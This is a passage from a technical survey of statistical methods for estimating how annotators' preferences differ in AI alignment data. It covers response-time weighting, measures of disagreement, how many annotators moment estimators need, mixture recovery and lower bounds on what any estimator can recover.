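An annotator with a strong preference between two outputs usually decides faster than one with a weak preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses this to recover average utility from anonymous answers. In its drift-diffusion model, a running total starts at zero and moves randomly, with an average rate v equal to the annotator's utility gap between the outputs. The annotator chooses one output if the total reaches b first and the other if it reaches −b first, where b measures the annotator's caution.

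If we ignore response times, the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, with choice probability σ(2bv). If b = 1, an annotator with a gap of v = 2 picks the preferred output 98 percent of the time and takes 0.48 units of time on average, while an indifferent annotator takes 1 unit on average. A population of indifferent people and a population of two equally large, strongly opposed camps both split 50/50, but the opposed camps answer faster.

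To estimate average utility, record each choice as Z = 1 or Z = −1. A person's average Z is tanh(bv), which flattens out as v grows, so choices alone understate strong preferences. The paper corrects for this by multiplying each choice by a weight w_b(T) that depends on the response time T. The weight satisfies

E[Z w_b(T) | v] = v,

so averaging over people gives the average utility gap, even if each person answers once. For b = 1, the weight is 3 for an answer at time 0.25, about 1 at time 0.5, 0.16 at time 1 and almost zero at time 2. Earlier, two populations split 50/50 under logistic errors although their average gaps were 0 and 0.5. With timed answers, this method recovers both averages.

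With linear utilities, the analyst can regress the weighted answers Z w_b(T) on the comparison vectors q. The estimate converges to the average weight vector, even when people's vectors have different lengths. The comparisons need to vary along every axis, but they don't have to cover every direction or include very small differences.

The analyst usually doesn't know b but can estimate it from the fastest answers. Let L(λ) be the average of e^(−λT). When λ is large, slow answers contribute almost nothing, and −log L(λ)/√(2λ) approaches b whatever people prefer. The error shrinks like 1/√λ. Combining the values at λ and 4λ cancels the largest part of it, and the remaining error shrinks like 1/λ. But λ can grow only slowly with the sample size, because few people answer very fast. The paper sets λ to (log n)^(3/2), which is only about 51 for a million answers. It proves that the final estimate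 converges to the true average but doesn't give a rate.

The fastest answers are also sensitive to reading time. If everyone spends time t₀ reading before they start to decide, the simple estimate of b rises by t₀√(λ/2), an error that grows with the sample size. The paper discusses adjustments for such delays. Reading time is a particular concern with AI outputs because it varies with response length and reading speed.

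The method also assumes that everyone has the same boundary b. An impulsive annotator with a low boundary answers quickly and so appears to have strong preferences. Graded comparisons have the same problem, because people may apply different margins.

If the model is right, timed answers contain more than the average. The density of answers Z = z at time t is proportional to

f₀(t) E[exp(zbV − V²t/2)],

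where V is the utility gap of a random annotator and f₀ is the density of response times for someone indifferent. Dividing by f₀ leaves a Laplace transform, which determines the full distribution of V once b is known. One timed answer per person, with comparisons in every direction, would therefore identify the whole distribution of weights. But inverting a Laplace transform magnifies small errors enormously, so the average is a more realistic target. Standard preference datasets don't yet record response times.

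### How many comparisons a measure of disagreement needs

Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*, assume nothing about utilities. Each person has a strict ranking of m alternatives and answers according to it. For every set of alternatives, the analyst wants to know what share of people would choose each member as the best. The paper sorts measures of disagreement by the largest set they require. Finding a person's favorite among k alternatives takes at least k − 1 comparisons, which gives the following requirements:

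| Measure | Largest set needed | Comparisons per person |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement index: how lopsided the pairwise votes are | 2 | 1 |
| Rank variance: how much an alternative's rank varies | 3 | 2 |
| Divisiveness: how differently its supporters and opponents rank it | 3 | 2 |
| Skewness of an alternative's rank | 4 | 3 |
| Kurtosis of an alternative's rank | 5 | 4 |

Rank variance shows where the second comparison comes in. The rank of alternative a depends on how many others it beats, and the variance of that count is

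Σ_b p_ab(1 − p_ab) + Σ_{b≠c} (p_abc − p_ab p_ac),

where p_ab is the share of people who prefer a to b, and p_abc is the share who choose a from a, b and c. The second sum adds up covariances, which depend on whether the same people prefer a to b and a to c.

Suppose that in one population all six rankings of three alternatives, a, b and c, are equally common. In another, half the people rank a first and half rank it last, with b and c in random order. Every pair splits 50/50 in both populations, so the agreement index is zero in each. But when all three alternatives are offered, 33 percent of people choose a in the first population and 50 percent in the second. The formula gives variances of 0.67 and 1 for the rank of a.

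Divisiveness and rank variance require the same data but can lead to different conclusions. Suppose there are 15 alternatives, and 5 percent of people rank alternative a first while everyone else ranks it last. The rank variance of a is then 9.3, compared with 49 if the two groups were equal in size. Its divisiveness is 14 in both cases, because divisiveness compares the two groups without regard to their size.

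Without further assumptions, each higher moment of the ranks needs one more comparison per person. Two comparisons identify every moment in Ge and colleagues' linear model only because one vector θ governs a person's answers to all questions. Under other assumptions, one comparison per person is enough. If alternatives lie on a known line and everyone's preferences decline on both sides of a peak, pairwise shares determine all the other shares, as they do for ideal points on a line. Pairwise shares also suffice in the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, but that model assumes that everyone has the same utilities.

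An analyst can find a person's favorite by asking them to compare two alternatives, then the winner with the next one, and so on. For ten alternatives, estimating every best-of-three share within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence takes about 230,000 people who answer two comparisons each. If people rank all ten alternatives instead, about 1,900 are enough, because each ranking shows the person's favorite in all 120 sets of three. But each ranking takes up to 22 comparisons.

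Estimating pairwise shares from the chain of comparisons, by counting a as preferred to c whenever the answers imply it, can also give wrong results. Suppose half the people rank the alternatives a, c, b and half rank them b, c, a. Half of them prefer c to a, but Ouaguenouni and colleagues show that the estimate from the implied answers would be 25 percent. This is because the first group's answers always reveal whether they prefer a or c, while the second group's answers reveal it only when the chain starts with a and c.

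### Do three-way choices and linked comparisons work for the same reason?

The following table compares the results, including Ge and colleagues' theorem on two comparisons.

| Source | Answer from each person | Main assumptions | What is identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | two linked comparisons | linear utility, types of length one, every direction | whole type distribution |
| Cherapanamjeri and colleagues | one ranking of three | normal utilities, fixed list of outputs | mean and covariance of relative utilities, up to scale |
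| Chidambaram and colleagues | one choice from three | linear utility, logistic errors, thin tails | whole distribution of weights |
| Tatli and colleagues | one comparison | ideal points, no errors, fixed list of pairs | share in each region on a line, but generally only bounds in higher dimensions |
| *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* | one timed comparison | linear utility, drift-diffusion with a shared boundary | average weights |
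| Ouaguenouni and colleagues | k − 1 linked comparisons | consistent rankings | share choosing each favorite from k alternatives |

Halpern and colleagues group pairs of linked comparisons, best-of-three choices and response times as slightly richer kinds of feedback. Linked comparisons and best-of-three choices show which preferences occur together in the same person. Response times, like graded comparisons, give information about the strength of a single preference.

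For error-free answers, the connection is exact. Someone who chooses a from a, b and c prefers a to b and also prefers a to c. In the linear model, the share of people who make this choice is therefore

Q_2(a − b, a − c),

the same joint share that Ge and colleagues use for two comparisons. If the developer can produce any output, a and its two rivals can give any pair of directions. Their proof then applies without change, and one choice from three per person identifies the whole type distribution. The dataset doesn't need to link answers by annotator, because each answer already contains two comparisons.

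Random errors make the two methods different. Suppose an output faces two neutral alternatives and answers have logistic errors. The table shows how often it wins both comparisons, either as two separate questions or as one choice from three:

| Population | Two separate questions | One choice from three |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 25% | 33.3% |
| Half have utility 1 for the output, half have −1 | 30.3% | 36.6% |

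When people compare an output with two others in separate questions and their errors are independent, those who are indifferent choose it both times 25 percent of the time, whatever the shape of the error curve. A correlation between the answers therefore indicates that people differ. When people choose from all three at once, a temporary liking for one output helps it against the other two, so the two comparisons are correlated even if everyone has the same tastes. To work out how much of the correlation comes from lasting differences, the analyst must know how errors behave, and Chidambaram and colleagues assume they are logistic. In the correlated probit model, Σ combines lasting and temporary tastes, and a single answer per person can't separate them.

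Both methods lose their advantage if the dataset separates answers that belong together. If developers convert rankings into pairs without recording which pairs came from the same ranking, the three outputs that 45, 45 and 10 percent of people like best appear only as three 50/50 splits. The compromise then looks the same as the two outputs that divide people.

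## How many annotators the moment estimators need

High moments can be hard to estimate even when the analyst observes the quantity directly. If 1,000 people each report a standard normal variable X, the average of X⁸ should be about 105, but its standard error is 45, or 43 percent, because a few extreme values dominate the sum. Preference types don't cause this problem because they have length one, so the utility of an output of length one lies between −1 and 1, as do all its powers. If the analyst could see the types of 1,000 people, they could estimate any moment of that utility with a standard error of at most 0.032.

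Types are hard to work with because the analyst sees only yes-or-no answers to random questions. Each answer gives little information about θ, so the estimators divide it by the small constant c_d, which also magnifies the noise.

### One annotator's contribution

Suppose n annotators each answer k random comparisons. Let χ_i be 1 if annotator i says yes to all of them and 0 otherwise. Ge and colleagues estimate M_k by

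M̂_k = (1/n) Σ_i (χ_i / c_d^k) q_{i1} ⊗ … ⊗ q_{ik}.

The estimator is unbiased for any n because each term's expected value is E[Q_k(q₁, …, q_k) q₁ ⊗ … ⊗ q_k]/c_d^k, which equals M_k by the earlier identification formula.

A single annotator's contribution is still a very poor estimate of M_k, whose length is never above 1. The product of k unit vectors has length 1, so an annotator who says yes every time contributes an array of length c_d^(−k). For d = 10, c_d is 0.129, and this length is 7.7 for k = 1, 60 for k = 2 and about 3,600 for k = 4. On average, one annotator in 2^k says yes every time and the rest contribute zero, so for k = 4 the estimate averages many zeros with a few very large arrays that mostly cancel.

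The analyst can use everyone's answers by swapping the two outputs wherever the answer was no. This is the same as coding answers as 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, and it doubles the signal from c_d to 2c_d. For k = 4 and d = 10, every annotator then contributes an array of length 223, and the variance falls about 16-fold.

### Where the dimension enters

For a single output φ that the developer chose before collecting the data, the number of dimensions hardly matters. Suppose φ has length one. The estimate of its kth moment of utility multiplies the k numbers q·φ together and divides by (2c_d)^k. The average of (q·φ)² is 1/d, and c_d² is slightly more than 1/(2πd), so d cancels and the variance is at most (π/2)^k/n. By Chebyshev's inequality, about 5,000 annotators are enough, in any number of dimensions, to keep the error in the second moment below 0.1 with 95 percent probability.

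Ge and colleagues use a stricter error measure, the spectral norm. A bound in this norm limits the error for every output at once, including outputs that don't exist yet. A developer who trains a model to maximize an estimated score needs this guarantee, because training will favor outputs whose estimated scores are too high.

One way to bound the number of annotators needed is to treat M_k as a list of d^k numbers and bound the length of the whole error. The squared length of one contribution is about (2πd)^k, so this approach requires on the order of (2πd)^k/ε² annotators. However, this bound counts the error in all directions together, when only the worst direction matters.

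Ge and colleagues do better by flattening the array into a matrix with d^⌊k/2⌋ rows and d^⌈k/2⌉ columns, where the brackets mean rounding down and up. For k = 4 this is a d² × d² matrix. The matrix's spectral norm is at least as large as the array's, so a bound on the matrix is enough. Each contribution becomes a column u, built from the first half of the directions, times a row built from the rest. The matrix Bernstein inequality then bounds the norm of the average error using the variance in the worst direction. Because the questions are uniformly random, no direction is special, and

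E[uuᵀ] = I / d^⌊k/2⌋.

Each direction gets an equal share of the variance, so the number of annotators needed falls by a factor of d^⌊k/2⌋, from order d^k to order d^⌈k/2⌉. For the fourth moment in ten dimensions, this is a factor of 100.

### The three bounds

Up to constant factors, Ge and colleagues prove that the following numbers of annotators suffice:

- for M_1 with one comparison each, (d/ε²) log(1/δ)
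- for M_k with k comparisons each, ((2π)^k · k · d^⌈k/2⌉/ε²) log(d/δ)
- for M_k with two comparisons each, (k(d + 1)^(3k+2)/ε²) log(d/δ)

The table leaves out the constants and sets ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The larger dimension, 4,096, comes from *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026), which uses embeddings from a reward model with 8 billion parameters.

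| Moment | Comparisons per annotator | Annotators for d = 10 | Annotators for d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M_1 | 1 | 3 × 10³ | 1 × 10⁶ |
| M_2 | 2 | 4 × 10⁵ | 4 × 10⁸ |
| M_4 | 4 | 3 × 10⁸ | 1 × 10¹⁴ |
| M_4 | 2 | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁵⁴ |

The Community Alignment dataset has 3,603 annotators, which is about enough to estimate the mean in ten dimensions. Estimating the fourth moment in 4,096 dimensions would require more annotators than the total number of people who have ever lived.

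### How loose the bounds are

These numbers are sufficient, but the proofs don't show that they are necessary. The proof for k comparisons contains a version without unknown constants:

n ≥ (2/ε²) (1/(c_d^(2k) d^⌊k/2⌋) + 2ε/(3c_d^k)) log((d^⌊k/2⌋ + d^⌈k/2⌉)/δ).

For d = 10 it gives 430,000 annotators for M_2 and 210 million for M_4, close to the figures in the table. But it assumes the original coding, which counts only people who say yes every time. Coding answers as 1 and −1 replaces c_d with 2c_d throughout, which divides the leading term by 4^k. The requirements then fall to about 28,000 for M_2 and 850,000 for M_4.

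The bound for two comparisons is much looser. To estimate M_4, the method estimates one coordinate of θ from the first answer and a product of three coordinates from the second, using a different weight for each of the d³ products. The proof bounds each weight by its largest possible value and then sums the squares, although no single question can make all the weights that large at once. The array of weights has the same Euclidean length for every question, because rotating the question only rotates the array. That length is at most (d + 1)/c_d, since c_d/(d + 1) is the size of the degree-3 factor in the hemispherical transform. With this bound, the matrix Bernstein inequality gives a required number of annotators that grows like d³ instead of (d + 1)¹⁴.

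With this correction and the better coding, the requirements are:

| Moment | Comparisons per annotator | Annotators for d = 10 | Annotators for d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M_2 | 2 | 28,000 | 25 million |
| M_4 | 4 | 850,000 | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| M_4 | 2 | 4 million | 9 × 10¹⁴ |

In ten dimensions, asking each annotator two questions instead of four raises the number of annotators needed to estimate M_4 about fivefold, not by a factor of billions. In 4,096 dimensions, estimating M_4 requires impractically many annotators with either two or four questions.

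The bounds hold for the worst population, but this estimator's error is about as large for most populations, because the noise comes mainly from the random questions. For the mean with the better coding, the average squared error is exactly (1/(4c_d²) − ‖M_1‖²)/n. In ten dimensions, this error is 14.9/n if the average type is zero and 13.9/n if everyone has the same type, so the estimator is only slightly more accurate when everyone has the same type. An analyst who knew that everyone had the same type could choose any type consistent with all the answers. If the answers were error-free, that choice would be within ε of the true type after roughly d/ε answers, instead of d/ε².

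### Precision and random errors

An error of 0.1 can be large compared with the moment. The diagonal entries of M_2 add up to 1, so in a population spread evenly over ten dimensions, the mean square utility of every output of length one is only 0.1. An estimate within 0.1 is accurate enough to find an axis that sharply divides the population, but not to show the finer differences between axes. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the number of people needed to estimate M_2 from 28,000 to 2.7 million. In 4,096 dimensions, the mean square utility in an evenly spread population is 1/4,096, and estimating it within 10 percent would take about 4 × 10¹⁴ people.

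Random errors increase the number of annotators needed because they shrink c_d. With logistic errors, d = 10 and comparisons of length one, c_d falls from 0.129 to 0.024. The variance of the estimate of M_2 depends on the fourth power of c_d, so the number of annotators needed grows almost 800-fold, from 28,000 to about 21 million. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most types, so the typical utility gap is about 1/√d and people answer almost at random. For large d, c_d is about 1/(4d), so the number of annotators needed to estimate the mean grows like d² instead of d. Pairs of outputs that differ more produce larger utility gaps, which reduces the number needed.

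### Graded comparisons

Ge and colleagues leave the sample complexity of graded comparisons open. Their estimator divides by a factor that depends on the margin τ and vanishes at the blind spots, so they can't bound the noise without a bound on how close a given margin is to a blind spot.

The second moment has no blind spots, so the matrix Bernstein inequality does give a figure for it. The factor is

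c_d τ (1 − τ²)^((d−1)/2),

which is largest when τ = 1/√d. In ten dimensions the best margin is 0.32, and about 76,000 people who answer one graded comparison each are enough to estimate M_2 within 0.1 with 95 percent probability. That is less than three times the requirement for two linked comparisons. But the calculation assumes that everyone applies exactly this margin, without errors. In 4,096 dimensions the best margin is 1/64, and at a margin of one half the factor is smaller than 10^(−250).

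### Types that lie in fewer dimensions

The estimators would need far fewer annotators if people differed along only a few axes. If all types lie in a known K-dimensional subspace, K replaces d in every bound. With K = 20, the number of annotators in the second table falls from 25 million to about 65,000 for M_2, and from 4 × 10¹¹ to about 4 million for M_4.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) builds this assumption into a reward model. It learns a small set of basis rewards from everyone's comparisons and describes each annotator by a weighted average of them. For a new annotator, it keeps the basis fixed and estimates only the weights in that average. When the basis rewards are linear in the embedding, every annotator's vector of embedding weights lies in the subspace that the basis spans.

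Their published accuracy figures aren't reliable evidence for the assumption, because a bug in the data preparation affected the results, as they told Eldagla and colleagues. Eldagla and colleagues fitted their own version, with 1 to 20 basis rewards, to Community Alignment data from 200 people, who had a median of 225 comparisons each. Removing the individual part of each person's weights changed accuracy on new comparisons by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. People may still differ in ways this model didn't capture, but the result doesn't show which few axes would be enough.

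The analyst also has to find the subspace. *Learning Mixtures of Linear Classifiers* (Sun, Ioannidis and Montanari, 2013) shows how to do this from one answer per person when the population consists of a few types and the comparisons have a normal distribution. The method uses half the data to estimate a direction r̂ from the average of answer × comparison q, with answers coded as 1 and −1. In the other half, it flips every answer to a comparison that points away from r̂ and averages flipped answer × qqᵀ. Without flipping, this average would be zero for comparisons centered on zero, because swapping two outputs reverses the answer but leaves qqᵀ unchanged. With flipping, most of the matrix's eigenvalues are nearly equal, and the eigenvectors of the few that differ from the rest span the subspace, except that they may miss r̂, which the analyst can add.

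Sun and colleagues prove that well over d answers are enough, and their method doesn't require knowing how random errors behave. But they assume that the types are linearly independent, so the population can't include both a type and its opposite. A developer worried about opposed camps would need linked answers, and could then look for the largest eigenvalues of M_2.

### Populations with a few distinct types

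If a population has r types θ₁, …, θ_r with shares p₁, …, p_r, its moments are

M_2 = Σ_a p_a θ_a ⊗ θ_a and M_3 = Σ_a p_a θ_a ⊗ θ_a ⊗ θ_a.

M_2 determines the space that the types span but usually not the types themselves, because different sets of vectors can give the same matrix. If the types are linearly independent, M_3 resolves the ambiguity, and an algorithm called tensor decomposition can recover every type and its share from the first three moments. Ge and colleagues suggest this as future work. The method fails when the population consists of two equally large camps with opposite preferences, because their contributions to M_3 cancel.

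Tensor methods can still be expensive. Sun and colleagues note that an earlier one, for a related problem with numerical answers, was guaranteed to work only with far more than d⁶ observations. Oh and Shah (2014), in *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data*, apply tensor decomposition to a fixed list of N outputs without embeddings. Each of r types has its own Bradley–Terry scores, and each person answers several comparisons. If the types are different enough, the number of people that suffices is of order

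r^3.5 N³ (log N)⁴.

For two types and 100 outputs, this is about 5 billion, ignoring constant factors. The guarantee also requires r to be well below N^(2/7), so ten types would need far more than 3,000 outputs.

When each person answers one comparison, having few types makes the problem easier in principle but not necessarily in practice. *SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Mixtures of Linear Classifiers* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Sun, 2023) studies error-free answers from r types in d dimensions. If computing time is no concern, about dr/ε² answers are enough to learn how people would answer new comparisons. Recovering the types themselves takes a number of answers polynomial in d and r, provided every type has a minimum share of the population and no two types are too close to each other or to each other's opposite.

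The fast algorithms they describe need far more data, of order d^(O(log r/Δ²)), where Δ is that minimum distance. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that a broad class of algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages, can't do much better. In their hard cases, the types are arranged so symmetrically that the low odd moments vanish. Each comparison then splits almost 50/50, and only high odd moments distinguish the population from one that answers at random. This is consistent with Sun and colleagues' result, because linearly independent types never average to zero and so can't be arranged this way.

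Mao and Wu (2020), in *Learning Mixtures of Permutations*, consider types that are arbitrary rankings, with no linear structure. A mixture of r rankings requires groups of ⌊log₂ r⌋ + 1 linked comparisons, or two for two or three types and three for four to seven. When people report complete but noisy rankings, the number of people needed grows only like the logarithm of the number of outputs. Noise has a larger effect. In one model, where a parameter φ close to 1 means rankings are almost random, the number of people needed grows like (1/(1 − φ))^(2⌊log₂ r⌋+2) for equally common types. Halving 1 − φ therefore multiplies the number by 16 for two types and by 64 for four.

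### More answers per person

Someone who answers m questions provides m(m − 1)/2 linked pairs for estimating M_2. A thousand people who answer 20 questions each provide 190,000 pairs, while 10,000 people who answer two each provide only 10,000, although both groups give 20,000 answers. If types are spread over many more than m directions, the variance of the estimate falls roughly in proportion to the number of pairs. If one direction dominates the population, the variance falls more slowly, roughly in proportion to m.

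Oh and Shah's bound has a similar trade-off between the number of people and the number of answers per person. In their example with two types, these are inversely proportional, so the total number of answers needed stays the same. This holds until the number of answers per person reaches the number of pairs on the list.

Asking each annotator more questions reduces the number of annotators needed only up to a point, because a small sample may not represent the population. Even if the analyst knew every annotator's type exactly, the matrix Bernstein inequality would give a sample size of about 340 people in ten dimensions and 680 in 4,096 dimensions for estimating M_2 within 0.1. These numbers are small, so for expensive annotators such as medical experts, asking each person many questions may be the better plan.

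Repeating the same question removes the embedding dimension altogether. Aiyer and Shao estimate average utility gaps between models under logistic errors without assuming linear utility. If one model wins W of m repeated comparisons by the same person on the same task, the natural estimate of the utility gap is log(W/(m − W)), which is infinite when one side wins every time. They replace it with

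H_W − H_{m−W}, where H_j = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j.

If the true probability of winning is p, the expected value of this estimate is the sum of (p^j − (1 − p)^j)/j for j from 1 to m. The infinite sum equals the true gap, log(p/(1 − p)), so the bias comes only from the missing terms, which shrink exponentially. For gaps of at most 1, ten repeats leave a bias below 0.011. To rank N models whose average utilities differ by at least ε, the analyst needs on the order of (N/ε²) log(N/δ) user-and-task combinations. Aiyer and Shao also give a method that randomizes the number of repeats, so that the average number stays constant as ε shrinks. The repeats must have independent errors, but people who remember their previous answer may give it again.

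### Why risk-adjusted welfare costs more

The √ε error in risk-adjusted welfare, mentioned earlier, comes from the standard deviation. If both moments are within ε of the truth, Ge and colleagues bound the error in the variance by 3εB² for an output of length at most B, with εB² coming from M_2 and about 2εB² from the squared average. Since |√x − √y| ≤ √|x − y|, and the average itself is off by at most εB, subtracting α standard deviations gives a total error of at most

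εB + αB√(3ε).

For small ε the second term dominates. Since ε shrinks like 1/√n, the error in risk-adjusted welfare is only guaranteed to shrink like n^(−1/4), so halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as many annotators. For α = B = 1 and a total error of 0.1, ε must be about 0.003. In ten dimensions, that requires about 27 million annotators, compared with 28,000 for ε = 0.1.

When people nearly agree on an output, its estimated variance can be negative, and the analyst then has to replace it with zero. If the true standard deviation is s > 0, the error in its estimate is also at most 3εB²/s, which shrinks in proportion to ε. In the concision and warmth example, the output (1, 1) has s = 0.52 and B² = 2. With ε = 0.01, the general bound on the error in the standard deviation is 0.24, while the bound that uses s is 0.12. A developer choosing among outputs that clearly divide people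 therefore needs fewer annotators than the general bound implies.

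## Limits that no estimator can escape

A lower bound applies to every possible method. It can be proved by comparing two populations whose answers are too similar for n annotators to reveal the difference. A proof that something is not identified can also compare two populations, but the distributions of their answers must be identical.

### The same question t times

In the simplest case, every annotator answers the same comparison t times. Each person has their own probability p of saying yes and makes independent errors, and the analyst wants to know how p varies across the population. Only the number of yeses X that each person gives carries information, and

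P(X = j) = (t choose j) E[p^j (1 − p)^(t−j)].

The probability of any set of t answers from one person depends only on the first t moments of p. Two populations that share those moments therefore produce the same distribution of data, however many people answer.

When t = 2, two different populations can produce the same distribution of answers. In population A, half the people have p = 0.25 and half have p = 0.75, so everyone leans one way but wavers. In population B, three quarters have p = 0.5, one eighth have p = 0 and one eighth have p = 1, so most people have no preference and two small groups always give opposite answers. Both populations have a mean of 0.5 and a mean square of 0.3125, so in both, 31.25 percent of people say yes twice, 31.25 percent say no twice and 37.5 percent give one of each. A third answer from each person doesn't help, because both distributions are symmetric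 around 0.5 and so have the same third moment. With four answers, the share who always say yes is 16.0 percent in A and 17.2 percent in B.

Turning A into B means moving everyone's p by 0.25, so the Wasserstein distance between the populations is 0.25, and so any estimate is at least 0.125 away from one of them. With two or three answers per person, no method can guarantee a smaller error, however many people are sampled.

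*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) extends this argument to every t. Some pairs of distributions share their first t moments but lie at least 1/(2t) apart, so the expected error of any method exceeds 1/(4t) for some population. *Spectrum Estimation from Samples* (Kong and Valiant, 2016) constructs similar pairs from Chebyshev polynomials.

These bounds apply to the worst-case population, and some populations are much easier to recover. If a quarter of people say yes twice, a quarter say no twice and half give one of each, then p has mean 1/2 and variance zero, so everyone must have p = 1/2. Tian and colleagues found nearly this pattern in Norwegian data on dog litters. They estimated that the chance of a male puppy has mean 0.497 and mean square 0.249 across litters, and they found no sign that it varies.

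### How close the best methods come

Suppose N people each answer a yes-or-no question t times. The naive method estimates each person's probability p of answering yes by their proportion of yeses, then draws a histogram of the estimates. Its Wasserstein error is of order 1/√t + 1/√N. Someone with p = 0.5 who answers four times typically has a proportion about 0.25 away from p, and adding more people doesn't correct this.

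Tian and colleagues use moment matching instead. They estimate the kth moment by the average of (X choose k)/(t choose k), which is the fraction of all groups of k answers from one person in which every answer is yes. They then search a fine grid for the distribution whose moments come closest to the estimates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

π/t + t · 3^t · √(3 ln(2t/δ)/N).

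The first term shrinks as fast as the lower bound allows. The second comes from errors in the estimated moments and grows exponentially with t. For t = 5 and δ = 0.05, it takes about 60 million people to make the second term as small as the first. The method can do far better than this guarantee. From six or ten records per flight, it closely recovered how the probability of delay varied across 25,156 airline flights, each with at least 50 records to check against.

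*Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) studies the distribution of p that makes the observed counts most probable. The table gives the errors up to constant factors, where ε is any small positive number.

| Method | t up to order log N | Larger t |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 1/√t + 1/√N | 1/√t + 1/√N |
| Moment matching | 1/t | no useful guarantee |
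| Maximum likelihood | 1/t | 1/√(t log N), for t up to N^(1/4−ε) |
| Lower bound for every method | 1/t | 1/√(t log N) |

Vinayak and colleagues proved the second rate for maximum likelihood up to t = N^(2/9−ε). *Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching, with Applications* (Musco, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2024) extended the range to N^(1/4−ε). The proven range is still narrow, since for a million people log N is about 14 and N^(1/4) is about 32. Two conjectures by Vinayak and colleagues would extend it to N^(1−ε). The range could not go much further, because even if the analyst knew each person's p exactly, a sample of N people might not represent the population, which leaves an error of order 1/√N.

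For larger t, the exact lower bound is 1/(3e⁴√(t log N)), or about 1/(164√(t log N)). Vinayak and colleagues prove this using two distributions of p that lie within √(log N/t) of 1/2 and share their first e⁴ log N moments. The resulting counts have such similar distributions that a sample of N people can't reliably distinguish the two populations. Once each person has answered many times, pooling information across people therefore reduces the error only by a factor of order √(log N) compared with the histogram. For a million people, √(log N) is 3.7.

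Maximum likelihood doesn't make up for the missing information, because several distributions can fit the data equally well. If the counts for t = 2 match the shares above exactly, then populations A and B both maximize the likelihood.

Some summaries of the population take far fewer answers to estimate than the whole distribution. Aiyer and Shao's ranking by average utility needs only about log(1/Δ) repeats, whereas recovering the distribution of p to within Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ.

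### Why varied questions reveal more

In the linear model, two varied comparisons per person identify the whole type distribution. If everyone gets the same question q, however, an answer depends on a person's type θ only through p = ψ(θ·q). With t answers per person, the analyst can then recover only the first t moments of p, because each repetition lets the analyst average one higher power of p.

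If the questions vary, the analyst can weight each answer according to its question. As in the proof for two comparisons, one answer then gives every odd degree of θ, and a second linked answer adds every even degree.

Populations A and B show the difference. Suppose annotators have linear utilities and make logistic errors. In A, half the people have a utility gap of 1.1 and half have a gap of −1.1. In B, most people have a gap of zero, and the rest have gaps so large that they almost never err. If we now ask everyone twice about another pair of outputs that differ in the same way but by twice as much, the probabilities of a yes in A move from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.9 and 0.1. The share of people who say yes twice rises from 31 to 41 percent in A and stays at 31 percent in B.

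Repeating a question adds no information when annotators never err, because the second answer always equals the first. But repetition requires no model of utility, while varied questions help only if the analyst knows how a person's answer to one question relates to their answers to others. The linear model provides that relationship.

### Noise in the inverse transform

Even when the answers identify a distribution, estimates of it can converge very slowly. Inverting the hemispherical transform requires dividing each odd harmonic by a factor that shrinks like j^(−d/2) as the degree j rises, so the division magnifies noise more at higher degrees. Gautier and Kitamura prove that keeping harmonics up to degree T can magnify noise by a factor of order T^(d/2), and that no smaller power of T bounds the magnification.

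An estimator of this kind must therefore discard high degrees. Suppose the density has s derivatives and all types lie in one half of the sphere, so that its odd part determines the rest. Discarding everything above degree T causes an error of order T^(−s). Keeping the lower degrees causes a random error. There are about j^(d−2) harmonics of degree j, each estimated with a variance of order j^d/n, and adding these up to degree T gives T^(2d−1)/n. The two errors balance when T is about n^(1/(2s+2d−1)), which leaves a root-mean-square error in the density of order

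n^(−s/(2s+2d−1)).

An ordinary average has an error of order n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many people. Here, halving the error multiplies the number of annotators by the following factors:

| Dimension | One derivative | Two derivatives | Four derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 2 | 32 | 11 | 6.7 |
| d = 3 | 128 | 23 | 9.5 |
| d = 10 | 2.1 million | 2,900 | 108 |

The best T depends on s, which the analyst usually doesn't know. *Adaptive estimation in the nonparametric random coefficients binary choice model* (2011) gives an estimator that uses the data to set how much detail to keep.

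No estimator can avoid the slow rate. If types are spread evenly over the sphere, adding a ripple of odd degree T and height T^(−s), about the largest that s derivatives allow, changes the shares of yes answers by only about T^(−s−d/2). Changes much smaller than 1/√n can't be detected from n answers, so ripples of degree n^(1/(2s+d)) or higher go undetected. This alone forces an error of order n^(−s/(2s+d)). Combining many such ripples raises this lower bound to the rate of the estimator above.

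Random errors make the problem much worse because the curve ψ is then smooth and blurs the boundary between the two halves of the sphere. In three dimensions, with logistic errors and comparisons of length one, the factor for degree 5 drops from 0.031 to about 0.00002, so estimating that harmonic equally well takes about two million times as many annotators. At high degrees, the factors shrink exponentially, so the highest degree that an analyst can estimate grows only like log n, and the error shrinks like a power of 1/log n.

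Economists face the same difficulty. Dunker and colleagues suggest that weak identification of the density causes or worsens the numerical instabilities that researchers often report when fitting models of consumer demand.

### Quantiles and Fisher information

A developer may need only the share of annotators whose weight β on some attribute is below a threshold b, rather than the whole density. Escanciano shows that this share has zero Fisher information in several random coefficients models, including the logit model. The same holds for quantiles, such as the median weight.

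Fisher information measures how quickly the distribution of the data changes as the quantity of interest changes. Here it is zero for the share of the population whose weights lie below b. If a small share w has weights just below b, raising each of those weights by η to just above b lowers the share below b by w. For two outputs that differ by x in the attribute, this changes a logistic choice probability by at most wη|x|/4. As η shrinks, the share below b still falls by w, but the change in the choice probability approaches zero. The data therefore contain very little information about which side of b these people are on.

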